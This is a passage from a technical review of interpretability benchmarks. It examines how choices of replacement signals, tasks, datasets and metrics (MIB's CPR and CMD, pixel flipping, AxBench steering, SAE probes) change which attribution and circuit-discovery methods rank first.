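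Some misranking remains even when both scores use signals from other prompts. Part of it is chance, because the scores use different test prompts, and part arises because they measure different things. KL divergence reflects any change in the output probabilities, while Q reflects only whether the answer changes. A small change in the probabilities can therefore affect Q if it flips a close decision, while a large one may not if the model was confident in its answer.

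To test whether context distortion contributes to the wrong preferences, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment that differed by at least 0.5 points on Q and were misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the full model's signals to both circuits, on connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and counted a success only if the same connections corrected the order on the first set of prompts and again on the second. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, and these were typically the missing inputs of a single component.

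The missing context can decide which circuit looks better, even when the signals come from real prompts, which corrected 49 of 50 cases. But 50 attempts give many chances to flip an order, and a similar search might also turn correct orders into wrong ones. The restored signals may also supply information that a circuit couldn't compute itself. Geng and colleagues therefore treat the test as a diagnosis rather than a new score.

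### Different circuits for the same computation

If the replacement signal makes faithfulness unreliable, a benchmark could instead score a circuit by its overlap with a reference circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason to distrust overlap scores too. They kept the task and template fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, added a control that mixed all four, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

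Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average and circuits from different bands by 0.366. This difference is statistically reliable but only about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs on the same band.

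The circuits still performed alike. A circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test data, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. When added to a shared core, connections found for only one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as those bands' own connections did. To check that its tests can detect real differences, the team trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In those models, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

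This suggests that a circuit can have a low overlap with the reference without being wrong. Suppose a benchmark used one ACDC circuit from the largest model as its reference. Another ACDC circuit that works equally well, with an overlap of 0.385, would get an F1 of only about 0.56. EAP-IG circuits of the same size, which overlap with ACDC's by 0.28, would get 0.44. The two methods would score fairly close together, although ACDC's circuits reach 88% accuracy on the task and EAP-IG's only 2%. MIB uses overlap only for the model with a built-in circuit, where this objection is weaker.

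Bayat Makou and colleagues find that results also depend on how much of each component the evaluators keep. Evaluators can keep only the connections a method selected, or every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. For the connections shared by all five conditions, the second rule raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. This rule therefore hides connections that a method missed, and might favour methods that find the right components but the wrong connections between them.

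### Hiding parts of an image

Evaluators of input attribution face similar choices when they hide parts of an image. In a common test called pixel flipping, they divide the image into regions, hide them one by one in the order a method suggests, and average the model's probability for its original answer across all the steps. With a good method, the probability falls quickly if they hide the most influential regions first and slowly if they hide the least influential first.

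Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked five attribution methods and a random order by hiding regions of 100 photographs, starting with either the most or the least influential. They used 40 setups, which differed in the number of regions (25 to 5,000), the image classifier (two were used) and how hidden regions were filled. The five kinds of filling ranged from a constant average colour to new content generated by a diffusion model. The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings when the most influential regions were hidden first, and 23 when the least influential were.

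The changes also affected which method ranked first. The paper's example involves integrated gradients, saliency (which uses the size of the gradient) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer).

| Filling | Hidden first | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from other images | Most influential | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
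| Patches from other images | Least influential | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most influential | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least influential | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Changing either the filling or the order of removal moves integrated gradients between first and last place. Changing both restores the original ranking.

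Blücher and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how quickly the probability falls when regions are removed in random order. The average probability in that case is $R$. A method whose average is $M$ when the most influential regions go first beats the random order by $R - M$, which can't exceed $R$. If its average is $L$ when the least influential go first, it beats the random order by $L - R$, which can't exceed $1 - R$. Filling the removed regions with patches from other images disrupts the model's predictions and makes $R$ low. If $R$ is 0.1, no method can beat the random order by more than 0.1 in the first test, so small disturbances can reorder the methods. Filling the regions with a diffusion model keeps $R$ high, so no method can beat the random order by much in the second test.

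Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, adds the two gains:

$$(R - M) + (L - R) = L - M.$$

$R$ cancels, and the largest possible score is 1 whatever the filling. The 40 setups then produced only 7 rankings, which differed only by swaps between neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

Even when setups agree on a ranking, it may be wrong, and the filling can still favour particular methods. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions, also require a filling. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values using the same filling scored 0.47, and those using the average colour scored 0.40. This difference did not change first place, because LRP, the best method that assigns values to single pixels, scored 0.35.

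### Stopping a game at one frame

The choice of game frame can change an explanation even if the removal procedure stays the same. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a game-playing network. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. On one frame, the map highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which seemed to support the popular idea that the network had learned to aim at tunnels.

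If the network were responding to the tunnel, the highlight should follow the tunnel to a new position. Atrey and colleagues tested this by editing the game's state and redrawing the screen. The highlight grew stronger when they moved the bricks to the right and weaker when they moved them to the left, and it did not return when they mirrored the whole scene. In another game, Amidar, maps often highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score made the network play worse to varying degrees, but the highlighting hardly changed.

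Such checks were rare at the time. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing networks from 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

They did not rank the three kinds of map they used, but the Breakout result suggests how the choice of frames could affect a ranking. A benchmark that counted the tunnel as the right answer would give a map a higher score on frames with the tunnel further to the right. If another kind of map were less sensitive to the tunnel's position, the frames chosen could determine which of the two ranked higher.

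## Does the choice of tasks decide which method comes first?

Two scores are enough to change which of two leading methods comes first in MIB's circuit track. Mueller and colleagues tested circuit discovery methods on eleven pairs of model and task. One of their metrics, CMD, measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower scores are better. Two of the strongest methods are versions of EAP-IG, which here averages gradients over five steps between an input and its counterfactual. EAP-IG-inputs takes these steps in the model's input, while EAP-IG-activations takes them in each layer's activations, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers.

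Averaging the published CMD scores over different sets of pairs gives:

| Pairs included | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| All except Llama-3.1 on the two ARC sets | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| All except those with ARC | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| All except those with Llama-3.1 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| The three on which every method has a score | 0.043 | 0.030 |

These averages are calculated from the paper's table and do not appear in the paper itself. The table gives scores to two decimals, so rounding could matter. Rounding can't explain the reversal in the last row, because the two methods' totals differ by 0.04 and rounding can account for at most 0.03. It could explain the one in the second row only if most of the rounding errors were in the same direction.

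The reversal comes from Llama-3.1's results on the easy and hard parts of ARC, where EAP-IG-activations scores 0.30 and 0.37 and EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.11 and 0.22. On the other nine model-task pairs, the two methods never differ by more than 0.03. A plain average gives more influence to pairs on which scores vary widely. If each pair counted as one vote, EAP-IG-activations would come first even with all eleven included, winning four, losing three and tying four.

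A team that couldn't run an 8-billion-parameter model or that left out science questions would therefore have found EAP-IG-activations ahead. Neither omission would look like an attempt to influence the result.

### First on one model, far behind on another

Exact edge patching measures each connection's effect by replacing its signal in a separate run of the model, while EAP-IG only estimates that effect. On IOI in GPT-2, exact patching has the best CMD score in the original table, 0.02, although several methods score 0.03. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, it scores 0.49, compared with 0.02 or less for both versions of EAP-IG and 0.72 for random circuits.

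Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching doesn't score higher. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The second reason can't explain why it scores lower than EAP-IG, because EAP-IG also estimates each connection's effect separately. The smaller number of examples is the more likely explanation, but the published scores don't show whether it is correct.

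A later entry shows the same pattern. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, a method that scores whole paths through the network got 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.57 on IOI in Qwen-2.5. Both methods would have ranked at or near the top of a benchmark limited to IOI in GPT-2.

Time and memory limits also determine which scores exist. Exact patching takes too long on the larger models, and UGS, a method that learns which connections to keep, needs too much memory. Both have scores for only three of the eleven pairs: IOI in GPT-2, and IOI and multiple choice in Qwen-2.5. Averaging each method over only the pairs it has scores for would therefore compare methods on different tests.

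Hybrid-Ens, a shared-task entry that combines the scores of four discovery methods, averages 0.030 on the three pairs for which it has results. EAP-IG-activations has the same average on those three pairs, but it averages 0.095 over all eleven, so comparing the overall averages makes Hybrid-Ens look far better. Another entry, which filters out connections with unstable effects, has no scores for Llama-3.1 on ARC, the two pairs without which EAP-IG-activations would lead. It averages 0.080 on the other nine, and more than half of its total comes from a score of 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice. Without that score its average would be 0.034, about the same as the 0.035 that EAP-IG-inputs averages on the same eight pairs.

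Comparing methods only on the pairs they share removes this distortion but narrows the benchmark. The three pairs that all the original methods share cover two tasks and the two smallest language models. One of these pairs, a multiple-choice task with only 50 private test cases, accounts for most of EAP-IG-activations' lead.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of features

SAEs have done well in some studies and badly in others, and the task explains part of the difference. MIB's causal-variable track compares several ways of dividing a model's activations into features. A learned mask then selects the features that seem to carry a particular quantity, such as the answer to a question. The score is the percentage of interventions on those features that produce the expected output, averaged over layers. Three of the results for Gemma-2 are:

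| Quantity to locate | Original dimensions | Principal components | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an easy ARC question | 82 | 78 | 70 |
| Answer to a question about colours | 84 | 57 | 73 |
| Continent of a city | 66 | 63 | 64 |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. They beat SAE features in all four comparisons on ARC and lose in all six on RAVEL, the task about cities. On the task about colours, SAE features win three of the four comparisons. Mueller and colleagues suspect that principal components do badly on this task because it has only about 100 training examples. If so, the ranking depends on how much data a task supplies as well as on its content.

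On this track, SAE features score lower than the activations' original dimensions in all 16 comparisons, although sometimes by only a point. Changing the tasks would therefore affect whether SAEs beat principal components, but not the conclusion that SAE features offer no improvement over the original dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks include identifying whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. An ordinary probe predicts the answer from all of a model's activations at the last token. The SAE probes used only the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

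The team simulated a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. In one version, the researcher could choose only among five ordinary kinds. In the other, the researcher could also choose SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and had slightly lower test scores on average.

An SAE's main advantage should be that it has already divided the activations into meaningful features, which ought to help most when the data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore reduced the training set to as few as two examples and, in a separate test, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In a third test, they flipped up to half of the training labels and compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of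 these conditions.

They also changed the test data on eight datasets, for example by translating the text, and SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the changed data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations, where it did not activate on the phrase at all.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that SAE probes won on only 2.2% of their datasets, point out that the earlier study used just one. That dataset may have been one of the exceptions, but they had no access to it and couldn't check.

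Another explanation they offer is that the earlier study took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When they did this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to. The type of ordinary probe used for comparison therefore mattered as well as the choice of dataset.

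One of their results shows how a subset of cases can favour a method that is no better overall. Three language models voted on whether each sentence in the grammar dataset was acceptable, and the majority disagreed with about 25% of the original labels. Measured against the majority votes, a single SAE feature was about as accurate as logistic regression across all the sentences, but considerably more accurate on the disputed ones. If the overall accuracies are equal, the SAE feature must have been less accurate on the undisputed sentences, by about one percentage point for every three it gained on the disputed ones. It would therefore be better for finding mislabelled sentences, but no better for classifying sentences in general.

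### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares the same methods on two tasks that use the same concepts. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. In the detection task, a method must tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. In the steering task, it must make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gives each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

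| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Across the nine methods tested on both tasks, Spearman's rho between the two rankings is only about 0.33. The linear probe is nearly the best detector but steers worse than an SAE. A probe is trained to find a direction that separates two sets of texts, and pushing the activations along that direction doesn't necessarily make the model write about the concept.

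The ranking of the two SAE rows also depends on the task. Using training examples to choose the feature raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but makes steering slightly worse, a decline that a benchmark of detection alone would miss.

The ranking also depends on the layer. ReFT-r1 is the best detector at three of the four layers that Wu and colleagues tested, but ranks sixth at the other, layer 31 of the larger model. By contrast, the order of the methods hardly changed when the researchers made the concepts rare, so that only about 1% of the texts contained one.

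The concepts came from automatically written labels for SAE features, so every concept is paired with an SAE feature, but the label may describe that feature incorrectly. Wu and colleagues say that such labels often describe particular words rather than broader ideas, and that this partly explains SAEs' poor results.

### What happens when researchers choose better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench tested the wrong features. Some features respond to patterns in the input, while others affect what the model writes, and few do both. One feature they examined activates on the word "primary". Turning it up a little has no visible effect, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school". Turning up a feature for hair, in contrast, makes the model write fluently about a girl whose hair is a mess.

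To find the second kind, they turn a feature up while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure whether words related to the feature become more likely. They call the result its output score. They then reran the SAE part of AxBench on the larger Gemma-2 model, with and without a minimum output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
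| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. With the filter, SAEs overtake ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and come fairly close to it at layer 20.

However, at layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench's figure was present before any filtering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov suggest that their sample of instructions or the language model's ratings may have differed from AxBench's. Either difference could also have changed the scores of ReFT-r1 and LoRA, which they did not rerun. The fairest estimate of the filter's effect is therefore the difference between their own results with and without it, which is 0.25 at layer 20 and 0.08 at layer 31.

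The filter is also an inclusion rule that applies to only one method. AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the SAE average. ReFT-r1's average still covers all the concepts, including those for which the SAE has no useful feature. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 on only the remaining concepts, where it might also do better. In a separate test across all layers, a minimum of just 0.01 excluded about 60% of features. At layer 20, raising the minimum from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.338, before it rose to 0.546.

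In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the concepts instead. They matched SAE features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

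Prompting also improved, which suggests that tags such as "baseball" are easier to write about than AxBench's concepts. But the ratings for including the concept rose more for SAEs than for prompting, almost closing the gap, so easier concepts can't explain the whole improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original labels and got results close to AxBench's, so the low SAE score seems repeatable for concepts of that kind.

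The best way to choose features remains unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests the common practice of taking those whose activity correlates most strongly with the desired behaviour, and reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, this does not find the most effective set.

These studies partly answer different questions. AxBench estimates how well an SAE steers, on average, towards concepts from a fixed list, which matters to someone who needs a particular concept. The later studies estimate how well an SAE steers towards concepts for which researchers have found a good feature. Those results are more relevant to someone who can choose among the concepts an SAE has features for.

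### The benchmark lottery

Machine-learning researchers had already described this problem for models. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argued that a method may seem superior because it suits the tasks its field has adopted. Reviewers expect results on those tasks, and other researchers refine the winning method and work less on alternatives that might have done better on other tasks.

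To test the first step of the argument, they recalculated the rankings on existing benchmarks with some of the tasks left out. SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Six of the roughly 55 models came first in at least one of these selections, and almost 60 of the selections differed in the order of the top three.

On VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks, they compared the ranking of 32 models on each task with the overall ranking. Kendall's tau averaged about 0.60, so a typical task puts about four in five pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. Each of the benchmark's three groups of tasks had a different winner. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they list. It fell to third overall when they left out ListOps, a task about nested operations on lists.

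This is good evidence that task selection can change which model comes first, but it doesn't show that every change in ranking is meaningful. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of the same architecture, and models with similar scores can change places by chance. The later steps of the argument, about reviewers and research effort, rest on examples such as GLUE's popularity rather than a comparable test.

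The same calculation can be done for MIB, where there are 165 ways to choose three of the eleven pairs of model and task. On the published CMD scores, EAP-IG-inputs has the better average in 87 of them and EAP-IG-activations in 62, with 16 ties. The result depends almost entirely on two pairs, Llama-3.1 on each of the two parts of ARC. EAP-IG-inputs wins every selection that includes at least one of these pairs, but only six of the 84 that include neither. Removing any single pair from the full table doesn't change the winner, so a check that removes one pair at a time would not reveal this dependence.

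### Different images and different networks

Rankings of input attribution methods also change with the dataset and the network. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight methods on satellite images and on images of food, everyday objects and scenes. They paired the datasets with six image-classification networks in 13 combinations, and tested each combination twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. The rankings often differed widely across these 26 settings.

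However, the rankings stayed very consistent across copies of a network saved at different points in the same training run. Testing on ten such copies would therefore look like ten confirmations of a ranking but give little evidence about whether it holds for another network.

Some of the variation may come from the test rather than the methods. Networks can react differently to missing pixels, and Blücher and colleagues found that the way evaluators fill in those pixels can change the methods' ranking. ROAD, a procedure meant to make such evaluations more consistent, did no better than simple alternatives when Duan and colleagues tested it on a wider range of networks and datasets.

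They combine the settings into a single ranking by counting how often each method beats each of the others. This stops one setting with widely spread scores from dominating, as Llama-3.1 on ARC does in MIB. But the result still depends on which settings they include. The satellite images account for five of the 13 combinations and the scenes for only two.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, tested methods on eight image datasets and also found that results on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another. DeepSHAP did not always perform better than the related method DeepLIFT, although it has a stronger theoretical basis and takes longer to compute. The researchers also found that some methods complement each other and suggested combining them. If one method does well on the images where another does badly, their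 ranking can differ between images in the same dataset, and the dataset's average will not show this.

### When a changing ranking is useful

A ranking that depends on the task may accurately reflect where each method works. Gevaert and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend that users run a benchmark on their own problem instead of looking for a general winner. In AxBench, for example, the linear probe beats the label-based SAE at detection and loses to it at steering in all four combinations of model and layer. The pattern is repeatable and has a plausible explanation, and users know in advance whether they want to detect a concept or steer towards it.

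The reversal in MIB is much less useful, because someone studying science questions in a different 8-billion-parameter model could not tell from these results which version of EAP-IG to use. EAP-IG-activations does badly on science questions in Llama-3.1, but only this combination of model and task clearly separates the two versions. They tie on the easy science questions in Gemma-2, and on IOI and arithmetic in Llama-3.1. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation either, because EAP-IG-activations is slightly ahead on Llama-3.1's multiple-choice questions about colours. The table contains no other large model that could be used to test why the combination matters.

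Such a user might instead use the average over all eleven pairs. This is reasonable if the pairs resemble the problems the user expects to face, but Mueller and colleagues did not choose them for that purpose. For example, five of the eleven scores come from Llama-3.1 because it was accurate enough on every task to qualify.

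## Do metrics favour the methods that resemble them?

MIB has two scores for circuit discovery methods, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other even with the same cases, tasks and models. The leading method often resembles the score. It may optimise the score directly, approximate the same calculation, or rely on the same assumption about what should replace a missing signal. For example, Shapley values did better in the pixel-flipping test by Blücher and colleagues when they were calculated using the test's method of filling in missing pixels.

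A metric can fairly favour a method that resembles it. If a user wants the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour, a method that searches for exactly that should win. Resemblance becomes a problem when the score is only a proxy for the goal and a method gains mainly where the two differ. One check is to score the same outputs with a second metric that has the same goal but is calculated differently. If the method's lead disappears, at least one of the metrics measures something other than the goal, although the check doesn't show which.

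### Two ways to score a circuit

Both MIB scores start from faithfulness, the share of the full network's answer margin that a circuit recovers. Mueller and colleagues observe that some researchers use this ratio to find the components that help a model perform a task, while others use it to find every component that affects the behaviour, including those that work against the right answer. MIB therefore has a score for each purpose.

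For either score, a method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The evaluators measure the faithfulness $f$ of each circuit and plot it against the share of connections $k$. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, where a circuit has the same margin as the full network. Lower is better:

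$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

In practice, the evaluators join the ten points with straight lines and add up the areas.

Suppose method M finds circuits with a faithfulness of 1 at every size, while method P finds only components that push towards the right answer. The faithfulness of P's circuits is 2 until they contain half the connections, then falls steadily to 1 as the opposing components return. Circuits built by adding connections in a random order recover nothing until they contain half the connections, after which their faithfulness rises steadily to 1.

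| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| M (matches the model) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| P (omits opposing components) | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.75 |

P ranks first on CPR but does no better than a random order on CMD. Both results are valid, because P answers the first group of researchers' question and M answers the second group's.

CPR and CMD conflict because of how they are defined. At every size, $|1 - f|$ is at least $f - 1$, so the CMD of any set of circuits is at least its CPR minus 1. A method with one fixed set of circuits therefore can't have both a CPR far above 1 and a good CMD. EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2, but Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Matryoshka Attribution* and measured a CPR of 2.02. The same circuits couldn't produce both figures, so the method presumably ranks connections by signed effect for CPR and by absolute effect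 for CMD.

### Methods that suit each score

UGS is trained to select which connections to keep while leaving the network's output unchanged, which is close to the definition of a low CMD. On IOI in GPT-2, it ties with EAP-IG-inputs at a CMD of 0.03, but its CPR is only 0.96, less than half that of EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues find the low CPR unsurprising because UGS doesn't select only components with a positive effect. A circuit that matches the model at every size has a CPR of 1, so UGS can't score much higher while meeting its training objective. Resembling a metric doesn't guarantee a good score on it, since UGS has a CMD of 0.20 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG-inputs.

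MIB's measure of circuit size also favours some methods. It counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so methods that select whole components can't produce circuits as small as those from methods that select single connections. On IOI in GPT-2, the component version of EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.27, against 0.03 for both connection versions. The measure is reasonable for a user who wants the fewest connections, but less informative for someone who only wants to know which attention heads matter.

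A third way a method can resemble a metric is by using the same replacement signals. EAP's gradient estimates assume a replacement signal, which can be counterfactual, an average or a learned constant. MIB always uses counterfactual signals when it scores the finished circuit. EAP with counterfactual signals has a better CMD than EAP with averages on all eleven model-task pairs.

Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because discovery then resembles the test. But they also argue that counterfactual signals more precisely isolate the differences between the paired inputs, which the test is about. Testing the same circuits with averages would help separate these explanations.

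### Recovering a known circuit

MIB includes a small model with a built-in IOI circuit. Because this circuit is known, evaluators can use AUROC to score each method's ranking of connections without ablating anything. A method therefore gains no direct advantage from using the same replacement signals as an ablation test.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) |
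|---|---|---|
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP with counterfactuals | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The version with averages is slightly better at recovering the known circuit and far worse on CMD. Across the ten methods in MIB's table, leaving out the random order, Spearman's rho between these two columns is about −0.03. Exact patching strongly affects this figure because it is first in one column and last in the other. Without it, rho is about 0.35.

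However, the columns come from different models, so we can't attribute the reversal to the metric alone. As in InterpBench, the small model's training may have affected some methods more than others. Exact patching does worse than a random order on this model, which suggests that something about the model or the small number of examples affects the results. The 0.05 gap between the two versions of EAP also comes from a single circuit. The published table would support a firmer conclusion if it included CMD for the small model too.

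### Training a method on the score

Arora and colleagues provide a more direct test of resemblance. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, belongs to the same mask-learning family as UGS. It starts by giving every component or connection a score of zero. At each training step it does the following:

1. It draws a random number $k$ of parts to keep.
2. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher weights for higher scores.
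3. It runs the network with each part's signal mixed with its counterfactual signal, in proportion to the weight.
4. It adjusts the scores to increase the margin of the right answer.

The final scores give an order in which to add parts to a circuit. Other mask-learning methods usually learn a circuit of one size at a time.

This objective is almost the same as CPR. If $k$ now denotes the share of parts kept and is equally likely to take any value, the area under the faithfulness curve is the average faithfulness over random sizes:

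$$\text{CPR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_k[m(C_k)] - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The margins of the full and empty networks are fixed, so increasing the average margin $\mathbb{E}_k[m(C_k)]$ increases CPR. The remaining differences between training and the test are small. Training mixes signals while the test replaces them completely, and the test uses only ten circuit sizes.

The method ranked first on MIB's official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On IOI in GPT-2, its validation CPR is 10.59, which means that, on average, its circuits favour the right answer by more than ten times the full network's margin. By the inequality above, those circuits must have a CMD of at least 9.59, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. They may be excellent at showing which connections push towards the right answer, but they reproduce the network's behaviour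 poorly.

Arora and colleagues showed how much the objective matters by keeping the same method and changing what it was trained to optimise. The method selected whole components on ten tasks. Its average CPR was 1.67 when it was trained on the answer margin and 0.96 when it was trained to minimise CMD. Integrated gradients gets 1.17 on the same tasks, so a change of objective alone would put the method behind integrated gradients on this score. The lower figure isn't evidence of a worse explanation, because a method that tries to match the model should get a CPR near 1.

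The second experiment reversed MIB's intervention by replacing the signals inside the circuit and checking whether the answer changed to the counterfactual one. Both this test and MIB's favoured methods trained on the kind of intervention each test used, even though both are meant to identify the components responsible for the answer.

Arora and colleagues regard direct optimisation as a strength. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that attribution methods with two popular mathematical properties can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to changes in its input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended methods that optimise the user's actual task. This is a good argument when the user can write down that task, but it gives less reason to trust a method trained on CPR if the user wanted something CPR doesn't measure.

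### Large circuits and small ones

CPR measures circuit size on a linear scale, but its ten test sizes are bunched towards the small end, so the circuit with half of all connections gets 40% of the weight in the final score, while the circuit with 1% of connections gets less than 1%. Interpretability researchers usually want small circuits, but these hardly affect the score. Very high faithfulness at one size can also make up for poor faithfulness at another, because the answer margin has no upper limit.

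Arora and colleagues therefore propose a second score, compactness. For each circuit size, they calculate the share of cases in which the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one, so no case can count for more than 1. They then average these shares on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% of connections as much weight as the range from 10% to 100%. Compactness does not capture partial effects, such as a component that raises the right answer's logit without changing which answer ranks higher.

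The next table gives averages for methods that select connections, taken over twelve pairs of model and task (counting addition and subtraction as separate tasks). The compactness averages are calculated from the published scores for each pair. Edge Pruning, another mask-learning method, learns a circuit of a chosen size.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, all sizes equally likely | 6.59 | 0.83 |
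| Matryoshka, small sizes more likely | 6.29 | 0.92 |
| Edge Pruning | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |

EAP-IG-inputs moves from last place to first. Edge Pruning has a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs on nine of the twelve pairs but lower compactness on all twelve. This comparison uses the same models, tasks and data for both scores, unlike the comparison with the known circuit.

The two Matryoshka rows differ only in how training samples the circuit size. One version samples sizes uniformly on a linear scale, which CPR uses, and the other samples them uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which compactness uses. Each version does better on the score that shares its scale. The logarithmic version scores only slightly lower on CPR, however, so a user who cares about both scores could reasonably prefer it.

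### Recall of known neurons

A method can have a high CPR without finding the neurons that researchers already know are important. Feucht and colleagues used interventions to identify neurons in layer 18 of a Llama-3.1 model that help compute answers to questions about addition, months, weekdays and hours. Arora and colleagues then checked how many of these neurons each method placed near the top of its ranking. The CPR and compactness figures below are averages over the four tasks, calculated from their results for methods that select neurons.

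| Method | CPR | Compactness | Recall of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 5.94 | 0.49 | At least as good as integrated gradients |
| Differentiable binary masking | 3.48 | 0.23 | No better than chance |
| Node Pruning | 2.80 | 0.17 | No better than chance |
| Integrated gradients | 1.13 | 0.52 | Well above chance |

The two older mask-learning methods beat integrated gradients on CPR in all four tasks but lose to it on both other measures. They learn a mask at one level of sparsity, which can produce a large circuit with a wide margin without ranking the most important neurons first. Training them separately at many levels improved both CPR and compactness on MIB, but took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution and still performed worse.

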